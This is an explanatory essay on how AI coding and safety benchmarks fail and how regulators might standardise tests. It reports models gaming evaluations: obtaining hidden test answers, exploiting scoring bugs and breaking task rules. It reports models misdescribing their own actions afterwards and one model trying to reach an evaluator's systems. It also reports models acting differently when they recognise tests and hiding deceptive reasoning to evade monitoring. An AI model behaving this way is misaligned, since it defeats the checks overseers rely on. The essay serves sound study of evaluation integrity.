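Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks that the company Datacurve wrote from scratch so that models could not have seen the solutions in training. According to The Decoder, the change immediately altered the ranking. OpenAI's programming tool Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Claude Code with the newer Fable 5 came first with 77.

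New tasks did not solve the grading problem. Anthropic reviewed Fable 5.1's failures on DeepSWE and found that the hidden tests were often written to fit a single reference solution. The model failed some tasks because it checked for invalid input more thoroughly than that solution did. Anthropic had an interest in criticising the test, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 72.7% on it and Fable 5.1 had scored 67.4%. But OpenAI had found the same fault in Verified.

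Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, grades differently in its benchmark FrontierCode, which aims to measure whether a software project would accept a change. Programmers who maintain the projects write the tasks. A solution that fails an essential requirement scores zero. Other solutions earn points for quality, judged partly by an AI model.

This grading can also penalise good work. Claude Opus 5 scored lower when it spent more effort on a task, because it made improvements nobody had asked for. Anthropic found that a brief instruction to keep to the task recovered most of the lost performance, but published the official result without it.

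Cognition released a harder version in October 2026. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives scores on both versions:

| Model | Developer | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | Cognition | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 47.5% | 26.3% |
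| Muse Wonder 1.0 | Meta | 47.0% | 24.3% |

All six scores fell, by 9 to 26 points. Cognition's own model fell the most, so the company does not seem to have designed the new version to favour itself. The new tasks are larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code on average, and the grading is stricter, so the drops do not measure how far models had adapted to the old version.

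In November 2026 Anthropic used FrontierCode 2.0 to compare its new Claude Fable 5.2 with rival models. Fable scored 49.1%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1% (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). But Fable ran at a very high effort setting and Carbon at a medium one, so the comparison does not show how far apart the two models would be at equal effort. Anthropic also chose which tests to include, and one of its two new models led on 13 of the 15 scores it published.

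### Meta's special entry on LMArena

The dispute over Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was about deliberate tuning, not leaked answers or faulty tests. On LMArena, a visitor types a request, two unnamed models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply. LMArena calculates each model's rating from many such votes. There is no answer key to memorise, but a developer can tune a model to write the kind of reply that visitors like.

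The experimental version that Meta entered in April 2025 briefly ranked second among all models. Outside researchers noticed that it behaved differently from the version Meta had released to the public. Ferrara recounts that within days LMArena acknowledged the discrepancy and published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons so that people could judge the replies. It also revised its rules to make evaluations fairer and easier to reproduce. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it to the leaderboard.

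Meta's LMArena entry resembles a specially prepared pre-production car sent to a laboratory more than it resembles Volkswagen's software. A manufacturer that chooses which car to submit needs no software to recognise the test. Meta also labelled its entry "experimental", which was at least a partial disclosure. Ferrara compares the case to Volkswagen's software because requests from LMArena went to one model and requests from the public went to another.

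### Private tests and published scores

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the problem went beyond Meta's entry. LMArena let developers test unreleased models privately and then publish only the results they liked. The researchers identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

Publishing only the highest of many variants' ratings raises the score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose luck in the voting typically moves a variant's rating about 10 points up or down. A company that tests one variant gets the right rating on average. If it tests 27 equally good variants and publishes only the highest rating, that rating will be about 20 points too high on average. Real variants also differ in quality, and a company can reasonably release its best one. But the published rating is misleading if it includes the luck,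 or if the company releases a different model from the one rated.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data, while 83 openly available models together received less than a third. Developers can use this data to learn what visitors ask and which replies they prefer. In the researchers' experiments, training on the data improved results by up to 112%.

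LMArena replied that any developer could test models privately and that its policy on this had been public since March 2024. It argued that companies that chose to submit fewer variants than others had not been treated unfairly. It also objected that the 112% came from an automated benchmark, not from visitors' votes. It declined to publish scores for unreleased models because outsiders could not try them. It was willing, however, to reconsider how often it showed each model to visitors.

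Publishing the policy addresses the charge of secrecy, but readers still can't tell from it that a particular score was the best of 27. New votes on the released model do gradually remove the effect of luck, but not the effect of tuning a model to visitors' tastes. Both sides had something at stake, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and LMArena needed developers to keep submitting theirs.

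### Who bore the cost

OpenAI's first withdrawal put its later models at a disadvantage. By June 2026, GPT-5.5 had a score of 58.6% on Pro and none on Verified, while Anthropic could still advertise 95% on Verified for Claude Fable 5. A buyer who did not know these were different tests could easily have concluded that Anthropic's model was far better. Anthropic's model also scored higher on Pro, but by a smaller margin.

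Buyers could not compare all five models in R&D World's table on SWE-bench Verified, because GPT-5.5 alone had no score. They could still compare the models on SWE-bench Pro, but a month later OpenAI advised developers to treat those results with caution. Developers that entered only their released models on LMArena were also at a disadvantage, because Meta's special version ranked above theirs.

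Independent testers lost some of their work. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, describes how the center's staff set up Pro to compare models themselves. They checked their set-up by reproducing OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4, and they fixed faults in the software that runs the tests. Those fixes can help with other benchmarks, but the results on Pro are now much less useful.

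Errors in these scores can also affect safety decisions. OpenAI uses evaluations of coding ability when it assesses the risks of a new model, and the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, reviewed about 110 studies for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and found problems with contamination, gaming and developers' incentives across many kinds of AI test. The reviewers looked specifically for studies that criticise benchmarks, so the review does not show how common these problems are.

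Better benchmarks will take more resources to make. OpenAI recommends that experts write original tasks and keep them private, and it uses trained reviewers to grade answers in GDPval, one of its own benchmarks. It describes this approach as "resource-intensive". When it retracted its support for Pro, it called on others to build a replacement rather than naming one.

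## AI evaluations the model itself can cheat or recognise

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise emissions tests. An AI model can learn to exploit or recognise a test without anyone intending it, because developers reward models for good results during training and cannot foresee every way of getting them.

### Defeat devices that nobody designed

Ferrara defines an AI defeat device by three conditions, all of which must hold:

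- Detection: some property of the input, such as an exam-style format, differs between tests and ordinary use.
- Concealed change: the model behaves differently when that property is present, and neither the model nor its developer has declared this.
- Favourable gap: on the test's own criterion, the model does better in the test than in use.

The definition excludes a model that openly refuses a request because the request looks like a test of its safeguards, since the model has stated its reason. It also excludes a model that simply does worse on unfamiliar tasks.

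The definition does not mention intent. Ferrara treats intent separately, distinguishing devices that someone engineered from those that emerged in training. This fits the vehicle law reasonably well, because the American definition for heavy vehicles also depends on what a control does, not why someone fitted it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which intent is impossible. Researchers running a computer simulation of evolution wanted to keep out organisms that replicated quickly, so they checked replication rates in special test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly except during those episodes.

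The analogy is weaker for enforcement. A vehicle regulator can require manufacturers to declare every emission control and remove the illegal ones, but an AI developer cannot declare behaviour it does not know about, and there is no separate piece of code to delete. Retraining the model may also backfire. Kovařík and colleagues cite a case in which a model learned to hide the signs of deceptive reasoning after OpenAI penalised it for showing them, but kept the behaviour.

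Ferrara's definition also leaves out much of what evaluators call cheating. A model that exploits a fault in a scoring program may take similar shortcuts when it works for a customer. In that case it has not detected the test or changed its behaviour, so making the test harder to recognise would not help.

### Three results for one model

In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a result that depended almost entirely on how it counted cheating. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains its main measure, the 50% time horizon. METR has more than a hundred software tasks and has timed skilled professionals on most of them. It runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%, so a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed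 about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself takes. Leading models had a horizon of around 50 minutes when Ziegler, Barnes, Chan et al. (2025) introduced the measure.

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. In some runs, the model obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer.

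| How METR treats runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting these runs as failures gives too low a figure if the model could have solved some of the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. Leaving them out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model this capable. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust, and it warns that its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours in any case.

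A developer that counted cheating as success could therefore advertise a time horizon more than 20 times as long as METR's usual method gives. A rival whose model followed the rules would gain nothing from scoring its results the same way.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the independent evaluation relied partly on the developer's own figures. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. METR said it had not changed any conclusions as a result, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information.

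METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice more serious problems too. METR said it might worry more about a later model that showed far less misbehaviour, because that model could have learned to evade monitoring.

### How often models cheat

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied cheating by five models from OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope, or against its rules, that reaches the goal by a shortcut the task was not meant to allow. The institute used its cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system. Each test limits what the model may attack and how.

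Nobody told the models to cheat. Another AI model, the monitor, read the record of each run and marked any cheating. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples staff had identified by hand. The monitor can still miss cases, so its counts are minimums.

All five models tried to cheat in some of their runs. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which suggests that how a developer trains a model matters as well as the model's ability. Models often tried several methods in the same evaluation. In one test, a mistake by AISI made the task impossible. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

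Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable check, because they did not consistently acknowledge what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some described a forbidden action as permitted, which may have been a misunderstanding. The reasoning that models write as they work was not enough either. It often did not mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

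These figures cover attempts, including failed ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, searched its own past records for cheating that had worked. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report the share of runs in which a model succeeded by cheating:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Finding the answer | Exploiting the scoring |
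|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Cybersecurity | 0.3% | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Exploiting known software flaws | – | 4.8% |

These rates are also minimums, and they come from models tested before December 2025. Most are too low to change a benchmark's average score much. But METR's results show that cheating can matter far more when it affects the few long tasks that distinguish the best models.

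### Closing the loopholes

CAISI responded by changing its own tests, as described in its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. It now runs coding tests without internet access. In cybersecurity tests, models can install software and visit approved sites. CAISI also suggests removing files that reveal the answer, stopping models from editing the files used for scoring, and adding checks that the model cannot see. Similarly, the WLTP specified the tyre pressure and battery charging that the NEDC had left open.

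Closing a loophole can make a test less realistic, though. Programmers normally have internet access, so a model tested without it may do worse than it would at work. CAISI's earlier rules for one cybersecurity test were too strict because they barred models from looking up any further details of a software flaw, although a human researcher would reasonably download the program's source code to inspect it. The new rules allow models to download the source code but not to look up published analyses of the flaw.

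Rules help only if the evaluator enforces them. Otherwise, a model that ignores them scores higher than one that obeys. CAISI therefore recommends discarding runs that break the rules or marking them as failures. Finding these runs requires reading the transcripts, the full records of what each model did. There are too many to read by hand, so CAISI has several AI models review each transcript and combines their judgements. It started with reviewers that flagged too much, then had people check the flags and refine the reviewers' instructions. The reviewers became more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution to each task.

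Evaluators have begun to share these methods. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper with AISI and other evaluators, and a free transcript-review tool that AISI built with Meridian Labs. But the work is still slow. METR has several people check the runs that its software flags, and a full time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. AISI warns that faster model releases could leave too little time for proper checks.

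Evaluators also need to run the same test under the same conditions. The documentation for SWE-bench Verified did not specify whether models should have internet access, and CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that it had been running the benchmark with access while others ran it without. CAISI suggests publishing a specification for each benchmark of the tools a model may use and the rules it must follow, which others could improve as they find new loopholes.

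Even a test without loopholes can become too easy. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

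According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful. With human judges, there is no scoring program for a model to exploit. But people are slower than a program and may disagree, and a model can learn to write what they like, as happened on LMArena.

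### How well models recognise a test

If a model can recognise a test, even a long series of good results may mean very little. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to know whether its model will deliberately write insecure code. The company starts with a 50% suspicion that the model does so at random in 1% of tasks. Such a model would have about a 0.004% chance (0.99 to the power of 1,000) of passing 1,000 tests, so passing them all would seem to reduce the suspicion to less than 1 in 20,000. But a bad model that recognised every test could pass all 1,000 and still write insecure code for customers, so the suspicion should stay at 50%.

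Current models recognise tests well but not perfectly. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use, and asked questions such as whether the conversation was a test. Each model's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

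These scores measure what models can do when asked directly, but not how often a model considers the question unprompted or whether it then acts differently. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly.

Some apparent recognition is only a response to format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 smaller models that anyone can download. On ordinary transcripts, 24 did better than chance, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in earlier research. The researchers then used prompts in which some test questions looked like casual chat and some real requests looked like benchmark questions. The best score fell to 0.622, and two models that had seemed fairly good at recognising tests dropped to about 0.5.

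A model that responds to exam-style formatting can behave differently in a test without any deeper understanding of its situation, so whether it has that understanding matters less for the test's validity than it might seem. Volkswagen's software did not understand emissions tests either; it only compared distance with time. But evaluators can remove exam-style formatting much more easily than they can remove every other sign of a test.

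### When recognition changes behaviour

Nayan and colleagues also gave 35 models harmful requests, then repeated the requests with different framing. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. The models were therefore more cautious when told they were being graded, but just as cautious when told the situation was real.

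Most of the individual effects were small. Only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing showed a statistically significant change, although one model complied about 30 percentage points more often when the prompt called the situation hypothetical. Only one of 15 correlations between the study's measures was significant, the one between a model's skill at recognising tests and its response to safety framing. Evaluators therefore cannot use a single score for evaluation awareness to judge how far a safety test is likely to mislead.

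The kind of test a model thinks it is in seems to matter more. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, gave the Chinese model Qwen3-32B 55 harmful requests, 500 times each, and sorted the responses by what the model had written in its reasoning:

| What the reasoning mentioned | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| No test | 34.7% |
| A test of the model's abilities | 42.6% |
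| A test of the model's safety | 79.8% |

Part of this difference may come from the requests themselves, because an obviously dangerous request could both look like a safety test and prompt a refusal. When the researchers gave every request equal weight, the three figures were 38.8%, 48.7% and 73.6%, so the difference narrowed but remained large. The study covers only one model, and its requests were chosen because they often made the model mention a test. It still suggests that a recognisable safety test can greatly overstate how often a model would refuse a real user, while a hint of an ability test changes the refusal rate much less.

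Remedies against cheating, such as clear rules about what a model is not allowed to do and warnings about monitoring, may also make it more obvious to the model that the task is a test.

### Testing with real conversations

OpenAI has tried to avoid the problem by taking its test questions from ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

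1. Take a random sample of recent conversations between users and an existing model, and remove information that identifies the users.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Use another AI model to look for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds.
5. After release, repeat the same count on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

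The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. To see whether the method made tests harder to recognise, they compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in real use, in simulated use and in traditional tests. In traditional alignment tests, which check for conduct such as deception, the model's reasoning included a statement that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. The reasoning included discussion of how someone might be monitoring or judging the model in 62% to 76% of the alignment tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. These signs of awareness were roughly 100 to 1,000 times as common in the alignment tests as in real use. In simulated use, every measure of awareness was within 2.6 times its rate in real use.

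A separate check showed that traditional tests are easy to recognise. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with only 5.4% of real conversations. It relied largely on simple signs, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to create a particular solution file.

The simulation was also better at predicting how a new model would behave. When the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 84% of cases. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. For those kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was right in 92% of cases and the difficult prompts in 54%. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing would change from the previous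 model worked about as well overall, because many rates had barely moved. The simulation was closer in only 11 of 20 categories. Among the 11 categories with larger changes, it was closer in 8.

The simulation badly underestimated one behaviour, "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after GPT-5.4's release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated system and the real one, which OpenAI says it has since addressed.

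### How close this comes to a road test

Like the EU's road test for cars, simulated deployment replaces a known sequence with varied conditions from ordinary use. A developer cannot easily tune a model to a million different conversations, which contain few signs of a test. The check after release is similar to the on-board meters that record how much fuel cars actually use.

But a car in an RDE test drives through real traffic, whereas the new model only continues conversations that someone has already had. This makes the method closer to the CADC, the laboratory cycle that researchers built from records of European driving. The difference is greatest when a model works as an agent, because its actions change files and other systems, which then affect what it does next. Letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent.

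OpenAI therefore had another AI model imitate the responses of those systems, using the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past responses. When the imitating model lacked these materials, a model that compared real and simulated runs mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. With them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the rate expected from guessing. The result is promising, but it comes from OpenAI's internal programming work, where the company had complete copies of the code.

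The method can also miss rare failures. If a disastrous reply occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Past conversations also cannot show how people will use abilities that earlier models did not have. Williams and colleagues therefore want to keep traditional stress tests for rare and severe risks. The method would not have settled METR's question about GPT-5.6 Sol either, because it estimates how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, not the hardest task it can complete.

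Access to data may be the hardest limit. An independent group can test a car on the road if it can afford the equipment, but only the developer has recent conversations with its models. Williams and colleagues tried replacing them with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 published with participants' consent. Estimates based on WildChat were typically wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's data. In 64% of cases, the WildChat estimates were right about which of two models would misbehave more, compared with 50% for guessing.

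Using one company's conversations to test another company's model may add another error. Li and colleagues tried an earlier version of the method on conversations from several companies' models. Even after a new model had rewritten the last nine messages, how test-like a conversation seemed still depended on which company's model had produced the original. Outsiders can therefore use public conversations for a rough check, but a more precise check requires data that developers control.

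## Who can change the tests for all AI developers at once

OpenAI could stop reporting its scores on SWE-bench Verified, but it could not stop its rivals from advertising theirs. Moving every developer to a better test would require either an agreement among the companies or a rule imposed on them. An agreement is enough only if a company gains little by keeping the old test after its rivals drop it.

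### When an agreed date is enough

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between an old test that makes their models look better than they are and a new one that measures them accurately. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each company, with A's number first.

| | B keeps the old test | B adopts the new test |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the old test | 3, 3 | 5, 1 |
| A adopts the new test | 1, 5 | 4, 4 |

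Both companies would rather use the new test together (4 each) than the old one together (3 each), because customers and governments would trust the results more. But if only one company switches, it gets 1 and its rival gets 5, because its scores look poor beside the rival's.

With these numbers, A does better by keeping the old test whatever B does. If B keeps the old test, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 1 by switching. If B switches, A gets 5 by keeping the old test and 4 by switching. B faces the same choice, so both keep the old test. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to switch on 1 January doesn't help, because each company still gains by breaking it on that day.

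A large enough penalty for holding out can solve the problem. If a company is sure its rival will switch, it gains 1 by holding out, so any penalty above 1 makes switching the better choice. If a company doubts the rule will bind everyone and expects its rival to stay, it loses 2 by switching, so the penalty must be above 2.

Suppose that a company that keeps the old test while the other switches gets 3.5 instead of 5, perhaps because customers no longer believe the old scores. If A expects B to switch, A now prefers to switch too, because it gets 4 by switching and 3.5 by staying. If A expects B to stay, A still prefers to stay. An agreed date can then be enough without any penalty, because neither company wants to be the only one using the old test.

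It still takes a lot of trust. If A thinks B will switch with probability p, A can expect:

- from switching: 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p
- from staying: 3.5p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 0.5p

Switching is better for a company only if p, the chance that its rivals also switch, is above 0.8. Companies find it harder to trust each other to switch as their number grows. Suppose switching is better only if all five of a company's rivals switch, and each is 95% likely to do so independently. The chance that all five switch is about 77%, slightly below the required 80%. Public promises and outside checks can therefore be useful even without fines, because they make each company more confident that the others will switch.

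### What developers' behaviour suggests

Developers often call for joint action, but these calls are weak evidence of which numbers are realistic, because companies prefer to switch together either way. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google DeepMind agreed the same day, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They were discussing the pace of development, not tests, and their statements suggest only that they see some benefit in moving together.

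Their safety frameworks give a little more evidence. O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie decisions about release and safeguards to risk thresholds that they assess partly with evaluations. Some versions of the frameworks also depend on what rivals do. Under its April 2025 version, OpenAI could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI had to acknowledge the change publicly. In its February 2025 version, Google DeepMind warned that it might not adopt its own protocols unless others adopted similar ones.

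These clauses are mainly about safeguards, but they show that developers expect to lose out if they alone are strict. They don't show whether a developer would keep its promise once its rivals had kept theirs.

A company's behavior after a rival drops a benchmark is better evidence. Anthropic kept reporting SWE-bench Verified scores for months after OpenAI stopped, as we would expect if the reward for holding out were high. By the time Anthropic dropped the benchmark in September 2026, one of its models had scored 96%, so it had little improvement left to advertise. The reward for keeping an old benchmark probably shrinks as scores approach the maximum and customers lose interest, though this is only one case.

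Outsiders can also reduce the reward. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro in its ranking, it could test released models on the replacement without the developers' agreement. So for public tests of ability, the 3.5 is probably more accurate, and a date or a well-known ranking may be enough.

Pre-release safety tests are different because outsiders cannot run them without the developer's permission, and O'Brien argues that even evaluators who get permission lack the time and access for rigorous testing. A stricter test may also reveal a danger that delays the model or requires expensive safeguards, while a rival with a weaker test keeps selling. The reward for holding out is then probably closer to 5, and an agreed date will not be enough.

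### Rules that require a test without choosing one

No law or agreement yet requires all the leading AI developers to take the same public test. Most existing rules require a developer to do some testing, or to explain its testing, but let the developer choose the tests.

| Rule or body | Who it covers | Main dates | What it does about tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models in the EU | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Requires evaluation but names no test |
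| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | In force since January 2026 | Requires developers to publish their own approach |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | From January 2027 | Requires developers to publish their own approach |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | From January 2027, audits from 2028 | Adds an annual independent audit |
| CAISI agreements | Developers that sign | Three added in May 2026 | CAISI tests models before release |
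| US executive order | Developers that volunteer | Signed in June 2026 | Uses classified benchmarks to decide which models it covers |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Any evaluator that chooses to follow it | Draft of January 2026 | Advises on how to choose, run and report benchmarks |
| White House accord | Six companies | Auditors by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Requires checks on each company's own controls |

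The EU has the strongest powers. Article 55 of the AI Act (2024) requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission can evaluate such a model itself and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

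Developers still largely choose their own "standardised protocols". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, and lets them choose among methods such as benchmarks, simulations and red teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave. Signing the code is voluntary. Meta declined in 2025, though the Act still applies to it.

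Providers can rely on the code until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that companies can follow to show compliance. Such a standard could include a common test protocol. A company could still use another method, but would have to convince the Commission that it was adequate. The EU therefore already has most of the legal mechanisms it would need to change a test for every major developer on its market.

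American states rely more on disclosure. California requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and take account of national and international standards. If NIST issued a standard test, these developers would have to explain publicly how they had taken it into account, even though no federal law required them to use it. New York's law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

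Illinois goes further by requiring outside audits, and is the first state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised. But if one company promised a demanding test and another an easy one, both can pass their audits, and their test results still won't be comparable.

### American testing without a legal duty

CAISI is the closest AI equivalent to EPA's vehicle laboratory. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements with its predecessor in 2024. CAISI can therefore run the same tests on models from several competing companies. Unlike EPA, which can refuse to certify a vehicle, it cannot stop a company from selling a model.

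President Trump added a second voluntary check in an executive order of 2 June 2026. A developer can give the government up to 30 days to review a "covered frontier model" before release, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains. The government uses a classified benchmarking process to decide which models are covered. Newsday (2026) reports that the purpose is to check for national security risks.

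The administration finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote, "We can't have secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Secrecy has the advantage that developers cannot train models on the test questions. But it also prevents customers from using the results to compare models, and outside researchers from checking for faulty questions. Outside researchers found many such questions in SWE-bench Pro.

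Participation may also be less voluntary than it looks. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. Fortune reports that the government then worked with Anthropic on security before the models returned. This gives other developers good reason to cooperate, although such a threat is much less predictable than a published rule with a fixed penalty.

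NIST has focused on how to run tests well. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a NIST draft that covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. If developers followed the draft, readers could at least see when two companies had run the same benchmark under different conditions. NIST has also outlined a "zero draft" for a formal standard on AI testing.

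A separate NIST programme does provide a common test, which runs models on data their developers have not seen (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). Its first tests are for models that handle both images and text, so for now it covers only a small part of what matters for safety.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company sets up controls to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee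 of the board oversees all of this.

The accord had no deadlines until the companies met administration officials on 3 December. They agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they aim to hold the board committee's first meeting. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

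The White House statement refers to "minimum internal standards for internal controls", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That wording would let six companies adopt six different standards. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. No Chinese developer has signed it, and neither have Microsoft and Amazon.

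In terms of the two-company example, the accord does not penalise a company that holds out, but it could make each signatory more confident that the others will act. The companies' promise to meet regularly and establish standards may be the most useful part of the accord for changing a test. They could use the meetings to agree on a shared protocol, then ask their auditors to confirm that each company had followed it.

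Existing associations could draft the protocol. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety practices, but it cannot force even its members to use a test. In July 2026, an international network of government institutes published a best-practice guide to automated evaluations (NAAIMES, 2026). The guide does not cover how to build an evaluation or interpret its results, nor does it discuss in detail tests for AI agents, which are among the hardest to run consistently.

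### The American smog case

When competing companies agree on a test, competition law restricts what they may agree to. Authorities in the United States and Europe have accused carmakers of using joint work on emissions to avoid competing.

In 1969 the US government sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association under the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrict competition. The government accused them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls and in buying outside patents for them. According to Time's report of the government's case, the companies had adopted some controls only after firms outside the industry developed similar ones. Chrysler warned that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution.

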